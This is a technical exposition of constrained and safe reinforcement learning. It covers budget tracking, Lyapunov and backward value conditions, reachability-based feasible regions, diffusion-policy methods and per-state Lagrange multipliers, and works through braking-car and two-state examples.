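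Tracking the remaining budget can help even when the limit is on average cost, as it was in these Safety Gym experiments. Sootla and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can take either of two paths through a hazard. Both paths are within the budget, but they cross, and a robot that switches paths at the crossing may exceed it. A policy that receives only the robot's position has no information about which path the robot took to get there. On the pendulum, Lagrangian PPO with the remaining budget added to the state almost never exceeded the limit on average cost, while the same algorithm without it struggled to converge. Sootla and colleagues used identical settings for both and did not tune the weaker one, so the gap may be exaggerated.

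Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, use a related idea for an agent that runs indefinitely and must keep its long-run average cost within a limit. Their extra state z records how far the agent has overspent so far, so the sign is the reverse of Sauté's. They replace the infinite penalty with a smooth function Φ that is zero when there is no overspend, then curves upwards, and finally rises in a straight line. The reward for a step is

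$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \Phi(z_t) - \Phi(z_{t+1})$$

so the agent pays when it overspends further and gets some of the payment back when it recovers. Suppose the curve ends at an overspend of 10 and the slope after that is 4. Going from 5 to 6 then costs 2.2, and each unit beyond 10 costs 4. The slope works like a Lagrange multiplier that depends on the current overspend. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate values of Φ cancel and only the final overspend counts.

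Because the penalty per step is bounded, Yu and colleagues proved that the lost reward and the total violation each grow at most in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, apart from logarithmic factors. The average violation per step therefore shrinks towards zero. The proof requires a finite number of states and known reward and cost functions. Individual steps and whole stretches of a run can still exceed the limit.

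### Why exact budgets are hard to compute

An algorithm can forbid actions that might exceed the budget, instead of only penalizing them. McMahan and Zhu do this for anytime budgets, which cap the cumulative cost at every step. They add the cumulative cost to the state and allow an action only if its largest possible cost would keep the total within the budget. Starting from the initial state with a total of zero, their algorithm works forwards to list every combination of state and total that allowed actions can produce. It then works backwards to find the best policy, which also rules out actions that fit the budget now but could later leave no allowed action.

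This always finds the best policy, and that policy never needs to randomise. But the number of possible totals can be too large to handle easily. If the agent can accept or decline a cost at each of 30 steps, and the costs are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every combination of choices gives a different total, which makes more than a billion totals.

McMahan and Zhu proved that no algorithm can avoid this in general, unless P = NP, because the problem includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. At each step the agent accepts or declines one item, with the item's value as the reward and its weight as the cost. The problem is therefore NP-hard even with one state and two actions. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that respects them all is NP-hard. A CMDP that limits only the expected cost is much easier to solve, since linear programming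 can do it in polynomial time.

Rounding the costs lets an algorithm find an approximate solution in polynomial time, as long as the largest cost is not enormous. If a run has 10 steps and the operator can tolerate an overspend of 1, the algorithm can round every cost down to a multiple of 0.1. It then underestimates the total by at most 10 × 0.1 = 1. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy for the true budget and overspends by at most 1.

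The operator can also subtract the tolerance from the budget in advance, so that the policy never exceeds the original budget. The guarantee on reward is then weaker, because it is relative to the best policy for the smaller budget. If the only valuable action uses the whole original budget, even a tiny reduction rules it out.

In McMahan and Zhu's tests, all on random knapsack problems with only one state, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. The approximate method took about 2 seconds for 100 steps with a tolerance of 10 percent of the budget. On a smaller set of problems, the strict variant earned nearly as much reward as the variant that may exceed the budget, so the loss of reward seems to be mostly a worst-case concern.

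McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, showed that with a single budget, an algorithm can keep strictly to the limit and come as close as desired to the best reward. The algorithm tracks the reward that the agent still has to earn and looks for the lowest-cost way to earn it, so rounding affects the reward and not the cost. The rewards must be non-negative or not too large. The running time is polynomial, but the bound grows with the seventh power of the number of steps, so planning a run ten times as long could take ten million times as long.

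### Dividing the budget among future states

An expected-cost budget poses a different problem, because what one run may spend depends on what happens in the runs that turn out differently. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, solves it by having the agent divide its budget in advance. In state s with a budget b, the agent chooses an action a and also a budget b(s′) for each state s′ that might come next, subject to

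$$c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s') \le b$$

where P is the probability of each next state. Suppose b is 10, the action costs 2, and two next states are equally likely. The agent may give one of them a budget of 16 and the other nothing, because 2 + (16 + 0)/2 = 10. For an almost-sure budget, the largest allotment replaces the average, so neither state can have more than 8.

If the agent obeys this rule at every step, the whole run satisfies the original constraint. A budget can be divided in a huge number of ways, and making even one such choice can be as hard as solving the knapsack problem, so McMahan again uses rounding. For problems with a finite number of states, his algorithm earns at least the optimal reward and exceeds the limits by at most ε. It was the first polynomial-time method of this kind for chance constraints and for several limits of different types at once. The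 running time rises steeply with the number of constraints, and the planner must know the transition probabilities.

### Conditions on the original state

A much cheaper option is to give each state one fixed allowance, whatever the agent has spent before reaching it. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) took this approach in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They borrowed the idea from control theory, where a Lyapunov function is a quantity that must not increase as a system evolves. Their function L(s) is an upper limit on the expected cost from state s onwards, and a policy has to satisfy

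$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\Big[c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, L(s')\Big] \le L(s) \quad \text{for every } s, \qquad L(s_0) \le d$$

The inequality has the same form as McMahan's, with L(s′) in place of the budget the agent would choose. Applying it repeatedly from the start state shows that the expected total is at most L(s₀), which is at most d.

Chow and colleagues construct L from a policy that already meets the limit. L is that policy's expected future cost plus a share of the budget it leaves unused. Suppose a run has 10 steps, the limit is 10 and the initial policy costs 0.5 per step. It leaves 5 unused, which adds 0.5 to each step if divided evenly. With k steps to go, L is k, so the new policy's expected cost at each step can be at most 1.

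The cap of 1 per step makes the method conservative. A policy that incurs a cost of 6 on one step and none on the others is well within the total limit of 10, but it violates the cap. Chow and colleagues recompute L after each policy improvement. If the new policy incurs a cost of exactly 1 on every step, however, there is no unused budget to redistribute, and the cap stays at 1. Dividing the budget unevenly could help, but only if the algorithm can identify in advance the steps where a higher cost would be useful.

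For robots with continuous actions, a later version by Chow and colleagues corrects each proposed action so that it satisfies an approximate form of the condition. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* that this correction relies on a learned estimate of future cost and a linear approximation to it, and that errors in either can cause violations.

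Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, also take past costs into account, but only on average. Alongside the usual cost value function, their method learns a backward value function $B^\pi(s)$, the expected cost that the agent has incurred before it reaches state s. It then requires

$$B^\pi(s) + V_c^\pi(s) \le d \quad \text{for every } s$$

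At the start state, B is zero and the condition is the ordinary limit on expected cost. At later states, the condition limits future cost from that state, so the algorithm can improve the policy one state at a time. The estimates are for the old policy, so each update has to be small.

This condition can be too strict after bad luck. If one run in ten incurs an unavoidable cost of 12 and the others incur none, the expected total is 1.2, far below a limit of 10. But in the state that follows the unavoidable cost, the past cost alone exceeds the limit, so no policy satisfies the condition.

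The condition can also be too lenient for an individual run. Suppose the budget is 10, and half the runs reach a crossing after incurring a cost of 8 while the other half have incurred none. B is then 4, so the condition allows a further cost of 6, and the runs that had already incurred 8 can end with a total of 14. In those runs, Sauté's extra state would record a remaining budget of only 2. Lyapunov and backward value functions avoid enlarging the state, but they guarantee only that the expected total stays within the budget.

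### Turning the worst step into a sum

Zhao and colleagues start from a limit on the cost of each step and convert it into a constraint that behaves like a budget. They calculate that with a separate constraint for every step, computing time would grow almost as the cube of the episode length, which would be impractical. Their method, State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (SCPO), instead limits the largest single-step cost in the episode, so it needs only one constraint for each type of cost.

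A maximum is not a sum, so the usual value functions do not apply to it directly. SCPO solves this by adding the largest cost so far, M, to the state and recording only the increases:

$$D_0 = c_0, \qquad D_t = \max(c_t - M_t,\, 0) \ \text{ for later steps}$$

If the costs of four steps are 1, 3, 2 and 5, the running maximum is 1, 3, 3 and 5. Its increments are 1, 2, 0 and 2, which add up to 5, the cost of the worst step. The algorithm can treat these increments as an ordinary undiscounted cost and keep their expected sum below the limit w.

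Because SCPO limits the expected maximum cost, harmless runs can still offset runs whose worst step is far above w. When the cost is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, the expected maximum is the probability that a run contains an unsafe step. SCPO's constraint is then a joint chance constraint, and the running maximum serves the same purpose as the memory bit used by Cordiano and colleagues. The constraint still averages over start states.

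Zhao and colleagues proved that the expected maximum stays within the limit after each update if SCPO solves the update exactly. Each new policy must stay close to the old one, and the estimated maximum must stay below the limit by a safety margin that grows with episode length. In practice, SCPO estimates these quantities from samples, approximates the update, and needs a fallback when no nearby policy meets the constraint, so the theorem does not fully cover the policies SCPO trains.

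Zhao and colleagues tested SCPO on simulated robot locomotion, using neural network policies with thousands of parameters, and report in their preprint *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) that it clearly outperformed earlier methods. They acknowledge that violations can still occur after deployment because the theory holds only in expectation. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), a follow-up, replaces the expected maximum with an upper bound that the worst step should stay below with high probability.

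## Which states can be kept safe at all, and how is that set learned?

No algorithm can enforce a limit in a state from which a violation is unavoidable. Suppose a car heading for a wall can brake at up to 5 m/s². Its stopping distance from speed v is v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10, so it needs 10 m at 10 m/s and 40 m at 20 m/s. At 10 m/s with 8 m to go, the car has not hit anything yet, but no policy can prevent the collision.

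A state is feasible if at least one policy satisfies the constraint from there, and infeasible otherwise. For the car, the feasible states are those where the distance d is at least v²/10. Each policy also has its own feasible region, the set of states from which that policy satisfies the constraint. A policy that never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² needs v²/5, or 20 m at 10 m/s, so a car at that speed with 15 m to go is in a feasible state but outside this policy's region. The largest feasible region is the set of all feasible states. A policy that always brakes as hard as possible satisfies the constraint from every state in it, but the car stops and makes no further progress.

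*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) makes the same distinction between states that are safe now and states that a given policy keeps safe. It calls a policy feasible if the policy keeps at least one state safe. This is a very weak requirement, since a driving policy that is safe only when the car is already parked would meet it.

The region also depends on the constraint. Ma and colleagues limit the expected cost, so if a crash has a one-off cost of 1 and the limit is 10, every state of the car is feasible. From here on, the constraint is that no unsafe step ever occurs.

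### Safe now, impossible later

An algorithm can't check infinitely many future steps one by one, so it usually checks a simpler condition when it chooses an action. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish this condition from the actual safety constraint, which must hold forever. They call a state initially feasible if some policy satisfies the simpler condition from that state, and endlessly feasible if the condition can still be satisfied at every later step, whichever permitted actions the algorithm chooses.

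Suppose the car's controller checks only that the car will not hit the wall in the next tenth of a second. At 10 m/s with 5 m to go, the car will travel about 1 m in that time, so the state is initially feasible. But even if the car brakes fully from this state, it will hit the wall at about 7 m/s.

The short check can also let a car that starts in a safe state become unsafe. From 30 m away, the controller can keep its speed and pass every check until the car is too close to stop. Yang and colleagues prove that when the checked condition is weaker than the real rule, weakening the condition further can only enlarge the initially feasible region and shrink the endlessly feasible one.

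They demonstrate this with a simulated car that can brake at 10 m/s² and earns more reward the less it brakes. The controller plans several 0.1-second steps ahead, carries out the first action, then plans again. When its plans had to avoid the obstacle for only a few steps, some runs that started inside the largest feasible region ended in a crash. With ten steps, the initially feasible and endlessly feasible regions both nearly matched the largest feasible region. The number of steps needed depends on the system. For example, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² takes 2 seconds, or 20 steps, to stop from 10 m/s.

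A learned policy can also fail because it has not trained enough. In the same task, a neural network policy had a small feasible region after 10 training iterations and violated the constraint at high speeds. After 10,000 iterations, its feasible region was close to the planning controller's.

### One number for the whole future

A feasibility function F gives each state a single number, which is zero or less exactly when the state belongs to a certain feasible region. For the car under full braking,

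$$F(s) = \frac{v^2}{10} - d$$

At 10 m/s, F is −5 with 15 m to go and +2 with 8 m to go. Requiring F ≤ 0 at the next state replaces the infinite list of future conditions. The function v²/5 − d is also a valid feasibility function, but it describes the gentle policy's region, which excludes states that harder braking could keep safe.

For most systems, nobody can write down such a formula. Control barrier functions define a region through a condition on how fast the function may change. The alternative is to summarise the future safety of a policy and learn that summary from experience. Let h(s) be a safety value that is positive when the state itself is unsafe. For the car, h is −d. Two common summaries are the discounted violation count and the reachability value:

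$$C^\pi(s) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}[h(s_t) > 0], \qquad F^\pi(s) = \max_{t}\, h(s_t)$$

Here **1**[·] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The count is the cost value function when each unsafe step has a cost of 1. The reachability value is the worst safety value on the trajectory.

Suppose that h is −3, −1, +0.5 and −2 on four successive steps. The raw values sum to −5.5, which looks safe because the three safe steps outweigh the unsafe one. The maximum is +0.5, which shows the violation. The discounted violation count also shows it, because each unsafe step counts as 1 and each safe step as 0. With γ = 0.99, the count is 0.99² ≈ 0.98.

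If the third value were −0.01, the count would be 0, the same as for a run that never came near danger. The reachability value would be −0.01, which shows how close the agent came. Yang and colleagues therefore consider the reachability value better suited to continuous measures such as distance. The count is also hard to learn when the danger is many steps ahead. With γ = 0.99, a single violation 500 steps ahead adds only 0.0066 to the count, and a neural network can easily make an error of that size.

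The reachability value ignores how long a violation lasts. A robot that enters a hazard for one step gets the same value as one that stays at the same depth for an hour. This doesn't affect the feasible region, where neither is allowed, but it matters when the agent can't avoid a violation and has to limit the damage.

### Learning the reachability value

The worst value on a trajectory is either the current one or the worst of those that follow. This gives a recursive equation, in which s′ is the next state:

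$$F^\pi(s) = \max\{h(s),\; F^\pi(s')\}$$

For the largest feasible region, the agent should choose the action a that leads to the lowest future maximum:

$$F^*(s) = \max\{h(s),\; \min_a F^*(s')\}$$

Control engineers have long solved the continuous-time version of this problem, known as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, on a grid of states. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) explains that the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and that engineers had in practice used it on systems with at most six. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. A neural network trained on sampled steps avoids the grid. By 2022, researchers had published results for a learned value on a task with 112 state variables, most of them readings from a simulated laser scanner.

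However, the recursive equation has more than one solution. A parked car 10 m from the wall stays in the same state forever, so the equation becomes F = max{−10, F}. The correct value, −10, satisfies it, but so does any higher number, such as 1,000. If a network starts with too high a value for this state, applying the equation will never lower it.

Fisac and colleagues introduced a discounted version in 2019, which recent work such as *λ-Reachability* (2026) still uses:

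$$F(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\; F(s')\}$$

For the parked car, −10 is now the only solution. In general, one round of updates shrinks the largest difference between two guesses for F to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to the same answer from any starting point. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) proves this contraction property for a version in which the value also depends on the action.

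*λ-Reachability* interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends immediately and only the current safety value counts. Dangers further ahead therefore have less influence, so the discounted value is never higher than the true one, and a state always looks at least as safe as it is.

The table shows the effect on the earlier example, assuming that h stays at −2 after the fourth step.

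| γ | Value at step 1 (h = −3) | Value at step 2 (h = −1) | Value at step 3 (h = +0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.485 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.015 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | −0.44 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

With γ = 0.8, the first state counts as feasible although the violation is only two steps away. With a higher γ, the same error still occurs, but only in states farther from the violation. If h is −3 on every step before a violation of +0.5, the value k steps before the violation is 3.5γᵏ − 3. This is negative when the violation is at least 16 steps away for γ = 0.99, and at least 155 steps away for γ = 0.999.

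As γ approaches 1, the discounted value approaches the true one, but learning slows down. If each round of updates multiplies the error by γ, halving the error takes about 69 rounds with γ = 0.99 and about 690 with γ = 0.999.

Other forms of discounting avoid shifting the boundary. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) reviews two that keep both the reachability meaning and the contraction property. The simple equation F(s) = max{h(s), γF(s′)} shows that this is possible. It multiplies the safety value at step t by γᵗ, which makes a distant violation smaller but never changes its sign. But every state from which the agent stays safe forever then has a value of zero, so the value no longer shows how large the safety margin is.

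### Improving a policy region by region

Once an algorithm has estimated F, it has to use the estimate to choose actions. Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning does this with Lagrange multipliers. Some other methods need no multipliers, because the policy maximises reward inside the feasible region and minimises constraint violation outside it.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed the basic algorithm. Each round has three steps.

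1. Estimate the expected return of the current policy.
2. Estimate the current policy's feasibility function, and from it the policy's feasible region.
3. Update the policy to increase return inside the region and to reduce the feasibility function outside it.

The region can grow from round to round while the policy is still far from optimal. Inside the region, the new policy may take any action that keeps the next state there. At least one such action always exists, because the old policy would choose one. The new policy is therefore safe wherever the old one was.

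Outside the region, the new policy chooses an action that leads back in, if one exists. Suppose the old policy brakes gently and needs 20 m to stop from 10 m/s, but the car has only 19.1 m left. A tenth of a second of full braking slows the car to 9.5 m/s and leaves about 18.1 m. Gentle braking from 9.5 m/s needs only 18.05 m, so one step of full braking followed by the old policy stops the car in time. The next region therefore includes this state, and after enough rounds the boundary at 10 m/s approaches 10 m.

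Yang and colleagues proved that, with exact updates, the region never shrinks, the expected return never falls and the algorithm converges geometrically to the best safe policy. They report that, with neural networks, the algorithm had no violations on low-dimensional tasks, and fewer violations and better rewards than existing methods on high-dimensional ones.

Their later tutorial includes a small demonstration in which a unicycle has to get past a round obstacle. The state consists of the unicycle's two position coordinates, speed and heading, and a network learned the reachability value together with the policy. The trained policy avoided the obstacle, and its feasible region was much larger than that of a hand-designed barrier function. The region was close to that of a controller that planned many steps ahead, but the policy didn't have to do that planning at every step.

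### Learning the region from recorded data

Offline methods learn from a fixed set of recorded steps, so the agent does not have to visit dangerous states during training. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such method, FISOR, which trains the reachability value first, then the reward value, and finally the policy. Because these stages are separate, the estimate of the feasible region stays fixed while the policy learns, whereas in Lagrangian methods the policy and the multiplier keep adjusting to each other.

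To estimate the largest feasible region, FISOR needs the value of the safest action in each state. Taking the minimum over all actions would be unreliable, because the network may badly underestimate the danger of actions absent from the data. FISOR instead uses a weighted average that gives more weight to the safest recorded actions. At its setting of 0.9, errors on actions safer than the estimate count nine times as much as errors on more dangerous ones. If two equally common actions have values of −1 and +1, the estimate is −0.8, so the state correctly counts as feasible. If the values are −0.1 and +2, the estimate is +0.11, and the state counts as infeasible even though one of the actions is safe.

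The policy is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an action in several small steps. It learns to copy recorded actions, giving more weight in feasible states to actions that are safe and earn high rewards, and in infeasible states to actions that reduce the worst violation. One million training steps took about 45 minutes on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

FISOR can find only the region that the data supports. If every recorded driver braked gently, the data would not show that a car travelling at 10 m/s can still stop within 15 m. The learned boundary for that speed would be near 20 m, unless the network happened to extrapolate correctly.

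### Safe Score Matching

*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) applies the same division to an agent that collects its own data. It also uses a diffusion policy, because the safe actions in a state may form separate groups. For example, a drone facing an obstacle can pass on the left or right. A standard policy outputs a single bell curve over actions, which may centre on the average of the two and send the drone straight at the obstacle. In one demonstration, the diffusion policy used both routes from almost the same starting point.

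The method trains two critics. $Q_r(s,a)$ estimates the return after action a. $Q_h(s,a)$ estimates the worst safety value that will follow action a if the agent then acts as safely as possible. The policy should choose actions with probabilities proportional to

$$\begin{cases} e^{\alpha Q_r(s,a)} \text{ if } Q_h(s,a) \le 0, \text{ otherwise } 0 & \text{in a feasible state} \\[4pt] e^{-\beta Q_h(s,a)} & \text{in an infeasible state} \end{cases}$$

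where α and β set how strongly the policy prefers better actions. With β = 5, the default on the flight tasks, an action that lowers the worst violation by 0.2 is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely. The diffusion network learns the direction in which these probabilities rise, so each denoising step moves the action towards higher reward or lower violation.

The algorithm takes one action from the policy, adds random changes to it to create seven more, and classifies the state as feasible if the lowest $Q_h$ among the eight is zero or less. For a given critic, the only possible error is to classify a feasible state as infeasible, because the search may miss a safe action. However, the critic is trained on the results of the same search, and its estimates of $Q_h$ can be too high or too low.

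Li and colleagues tested a modified version on two speed-limit tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. The cost is the number of steps above the speed limit in a 1,000-step episode. The table gives averages over five training runs per method.

| Method | Safety condition | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost | Swimmer reward | Swimmer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Score Matching | Every step, no multiplier | 2,754 | 0.0 | 45 | 0.5 |
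| RAC | Every step, with multipliers | 5,014 | 391.7 | 75 | 14.5 |
| RESPO | Every step, with multipliers | 2,323 | 8.4 | 37 | 8.4 |
| CAL | Expected cost of at most 25 | 2,631 | 28.3 | 31 | 27.9 |
| ALGD | Expected cost of at most 25 | 2,695 | 42.0 | 49 | 6.5 |

RAC's high reward on HalfCheetah comes with a very high constraint cost because in two of its five runs the learned multiplier fell to about zero, and the robot then broke the speed limit at almost every step. RESPO trained for ten million steps and the other methods for one million. These tasks are a fairly weak test of whether a method can find the boundary of the set of states that can be kept safe, since a robot that is going too fast can usually slow down.

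Three flight tasks were more demanding: a drone following a circle within a narrow altitude band, a drone flying to a target, and a simulated F-16 that had to settle at low altitude. Safe Score Matching tracked the circle most accurately, ended closest to the target and stabilised the F-16 most often. Li and colleagues also had each method predict which starting states were safe, then ran its policy from those states. Safe Score Matching's predictions were the most reliable on the target and F-16 tasks. On the circle task, it accepted the fewest states as safe, and RESPO's predictions were more reliable. Because a state counted as safe if the method's own policy stayed safe from there, this test measures how accurately a method predicts where its policy is safe, not how close that region is to the largest possible safe region.

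The number of actions the algorithm compared during training also affected both violations and final error. On the target task, 2.2 percent of 500 test episodes contained a violation when it compared 8 actions. With 32 actions there were no violations, but the average final error rose from 0.32 to 0.45. When the random changes were smaller or larger, the number of violations did not fall steadily as the number of actions rose.

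Li and colleagues compared the method with two ordinary Lagrangian agents that had a cost budget of zero on a car navigation task. The comparison bears on how much the reachability value and the diffusion policy each contribute to the improvement.

| Agent | Policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Score Matching | Diffusion | 36.10 | 1.00 |
| Lagrangian | Diffusion | 36.34 | 1.27 |
| Lagrangian | Single bell curve | 29.01 | 5.67 |

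Most of the gap disappears when the Lagrangian agent also has a diffusion policy. The type of policy seems to matter more than the division into regions, at least on this task. About 6.5 percent of Safe Score Matching's episodes contained a violation, even though its formal constraint allows none.

### What randomness does to the boundary

So far, each action has led to one particular next state, as Li and colleagues assume in their analysis and Yang and colleagues assume in their tutorial. When the next state is random, the feasible region depends on how the algorithm handles bad outcomes.

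Suppose that on one trip in ten the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2 m/s². It then needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s, instead of 10 m. The classical approach plans for the worst disturbance, so it puts the boundary at 25 m. Ganai and colleagues warn that this can be too conservative, and they consider random dynamics a more reasonable setting.

Averaging makes the opposite error. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a discounted equation that allows for a worst-case disturbance but averages the value over random next states. At 13 m, the worst safety value is −3 on a dry road and +12 on ice. If the algorithm treats the ice as random, it averages these to 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 12 = −1.5, so the state looks feasible although one trip in ten ends in a crash. Averaging puts the boundary at 11.5 m, less than half the distance that an icy road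 requires.

Replacing negative safety values with zero prevents dry trips from offsetting icy ones. Ganai and colleagues define their safety measure this way, so it is zero whenever there is no violation. Any chance of a crash then gives a positive average, and the boundary returns to 25 m. A third option is to apply a joint chance constraint to each state. The boundary is then 10 m for an operator who tolerates a 10 percent risk and 25 m for one who tolerates 5 percent.

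### What estimation error does to the boundary

Even without randomness, a learned value is approximate. Li and colleagues proved that if $Q_h$ is never wrong by more than ε, the algorithm can mistake an unsafe state or action for a safe one only if its true value is between 0 and ε. For the car, an error of 1 m could lead the algorithm to judge 9 m enough to stop from 10 m/s, and the car would hit the wall at about 3 m/s.

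The remedy is to require a value of at most −ε rather than at most zero. With ε = 1 m, the algorithm never accepts a distance below 10 m, but it may reject safe distances of up to 12 m. Li and colleagues used no margin in their experiments. They also point out that nobody knows in general how to establish ε, because the critic learns from data that changes with the policy. Yang and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in the formal verification of neural networks, which can give guarantees but struggles with large systems.

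Errors near the boundary of the feasible region are particularly harmful because maximizing reward often leads the policy there. In the tutorial's braking task, the controller earned more reward by braking less, and a constraint on the reachability value let it delay braking until it was close to the boundary. A barrier condition on the same region made it brake earlier.

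## Why does each state need its own Lagrange multiplier, and does the method find the right policy?

Methods that divide the state space into a feasible region and the rest can work without multipliers. The alternative is to keep the Lagrangian method from CMDPs and give each state its own multiplier. Ma and colleagues do this to limit the expected total cost from each feasible start state to at most d.

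### One penalty per state

A CMDP with a single constraint has a single penalty in its Lagrangian. A limit at every start state amounts to a separate constraint for each one, and each adds its own penalty:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\big[V_r^\pi(s)\big] - \sum_s \lambda(s)\,\big(V_c^\pi(s) - d\big), \qquad \lambda(s) \ge 0$$

Here μ is the distribution of start states, $V_r^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from s, and the sum is over the feasible start states. If a policy violates the limit from even one of these states, increasing λ(s) for that state lowers L without bound, however safe the policy is from the others.

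Suppose a run starts in state A or B with equal probability and consists of one decision, whether to take a risky action. The policy takes it with probability p, which can differ between the two states. From A, the expected reward is 4p and the expected cost is 3p. From B, the expected reward is p and the expected cost is 4p. The limit on expected cost is 1.

| Constraint | p in A | p in B | Cost from A | Cost from B | Average return | Multipliers |
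|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 1 from each start | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 4/3 in A, 1/4 in B |
| Limit of 1 on the average | 2/3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 4/3 for both |

Each unit of cost brings 4/3 units of reward in A but only 1/4 in B. So when the limit applies to the average cost, the best policy takes risks only in A, where the cost reaches twice the limit.

No single multiplier can produce the policy in the first row. For the agent to take the risky action only some of the time in A, the multiplier, which is the penalty per unit of cost, has to be exactly 4/3, but with that multiplier the agent never takes the risky action in B. A multiplier of 1/4 would suit B, but the agent would then always take the risky action in A, at a cost of 3. The two states need different multipliers because meeting the same limit reduces reward by a different amount in each.

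### What the value of a multiplier means

If the multipliers and the policy are both optimal, they satisfy a condition called complementary slackness:

$$\lambda^*(s)\,\big(V_c^{\pi^*}(s) - d\big) = 0 \quad \text{for every feasible start state } s$$

The multipliers minimize L. Where the cost is below the limit, a positive multiplier would raise L, so the best multiplier is zero. A positive multiplier is therefore possible only where the cost is exactly at the limit.

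A positive multiplier measures the rate at which return from that state would rise if its limit were loosened. Raising A's limit from 1 to 1.1 would let p rise from 1/3 to about 0.367, and the return from A would rise by about 0.13, or 4/3 of the extra 0.1.

Ma and colleagues use the multiplier to classify states. A multiplier of zero means the state is inside the feasible region, a finite positive multiplier means it is on the boundary, and an infinite multiplier means it is infeasible. The boundary here is that of the optimal policy's feasible region, not the largest feasible region. In the example, both starting states have positive multipliers, but neither is close to being infeasible, because the agent could bring the cost from either one to zero by never taking the risky action.

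Their statement of the condition also omits the case where the cost is exactly at the limit and the multiplier is zero. This can happen if the policy with the highest reward has that cost even without the constraint.

At an infeasible state, the cost exceeds the limit under every policy, so dual ascent raises the multiplier at every update, in proportion to the excess. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the limit is 1. If the lowest possible cost from a state is 2, the multiplier reaches at least 1,000 after 10,000 updates. If the lowest possible cost is 1.001 and the policy achieves it, the multiplier reaches only 1 in the same time, which is less than A's multiplier of 4/3, although A is feasible. A moderate multiplier may therefore belong to either a feasible state or a slightly infeasible one.

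### Weighting by the start distribution

In a large problem, an algorithm can't add up penalties over every state, and it doesn't know in advance which states are feasible. Ma and colleagues therefore replace the sum with an average over start states, which the algorithm can estimate from samples:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\Big[V_r^\pi(s) - \lambda(s)\,\big(V_c^\pi(s) - d\big)\Big]$$

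This amounts to multiplying each constraint by the probability of its state. Where μ(s) is positive, μ(s)(V_c(s) − d) ≤ 0 is equivalent to V_c(s) ≤ d, so the weighting changes only the scale of the multiplier. The table uses this weighted version, which gives multipliers of 4/3 and 1/4. With the unweighted sum they would be 2/3 and 1/8.

Where μ(s) is zero, the weighted constraint becomes 0 ≤ 0, which holds whatever the policy does. If no training run started in B, the agent could always take the risky action there, at a cost of 4, without changing L. The network's output for λ(B) would then be extrapolated from other states. A very small starting probability preserves the equivalence in theory, but a state with a starting probability of one in a million is drawn on average only once in a million samples.

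Theorem 7 in their paper states that if an optimal policy and optimal multipliers exist for the averaged Lagrangian, the policy also solves the original problem. The existence condition excludes infeasible starts with positive probability, because their multipliers have no finite optimum. The theorem also needs the policy and multipliers to satisfy complementary slackness together. With λ(A) = 4/3, the contribution of A to the Lagrangian is

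$$4p - \tfrac{4}{3}(3p - 1) = \tfrac{4}{3}$$

for every p. A policy with p = 1 maximises it just as well as one with p = 1/3, but has a cost of 3.

### When the Lagrangian gives the right value

For any choice of multipliers, the highest value of L over all policies is an upper bound on the return of every policy that respects the limits, because the penalty terms never lower the value of such a policy. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the lowest bound. The duality gap is the difference between that bound and the best return within the limits. If the gap is zero, strong duality holds. Ma and colleagues assume strong duality, but report that their multipliers still indicated feasibility in complex tasks where the assumption may fail.

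For CMDPs, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved strong duality. Ordinary convex optimisation does not settle the question, because the return is not a concave function of the policy. Their proof instead describes each policy by its occupancy measure, the share of discounted time that the agent spends on each combination of state and action:

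$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

The return is the sum of r(s,a)ρ(s,a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, and the expected cost has the same form. Both are therefore linear in ρ.

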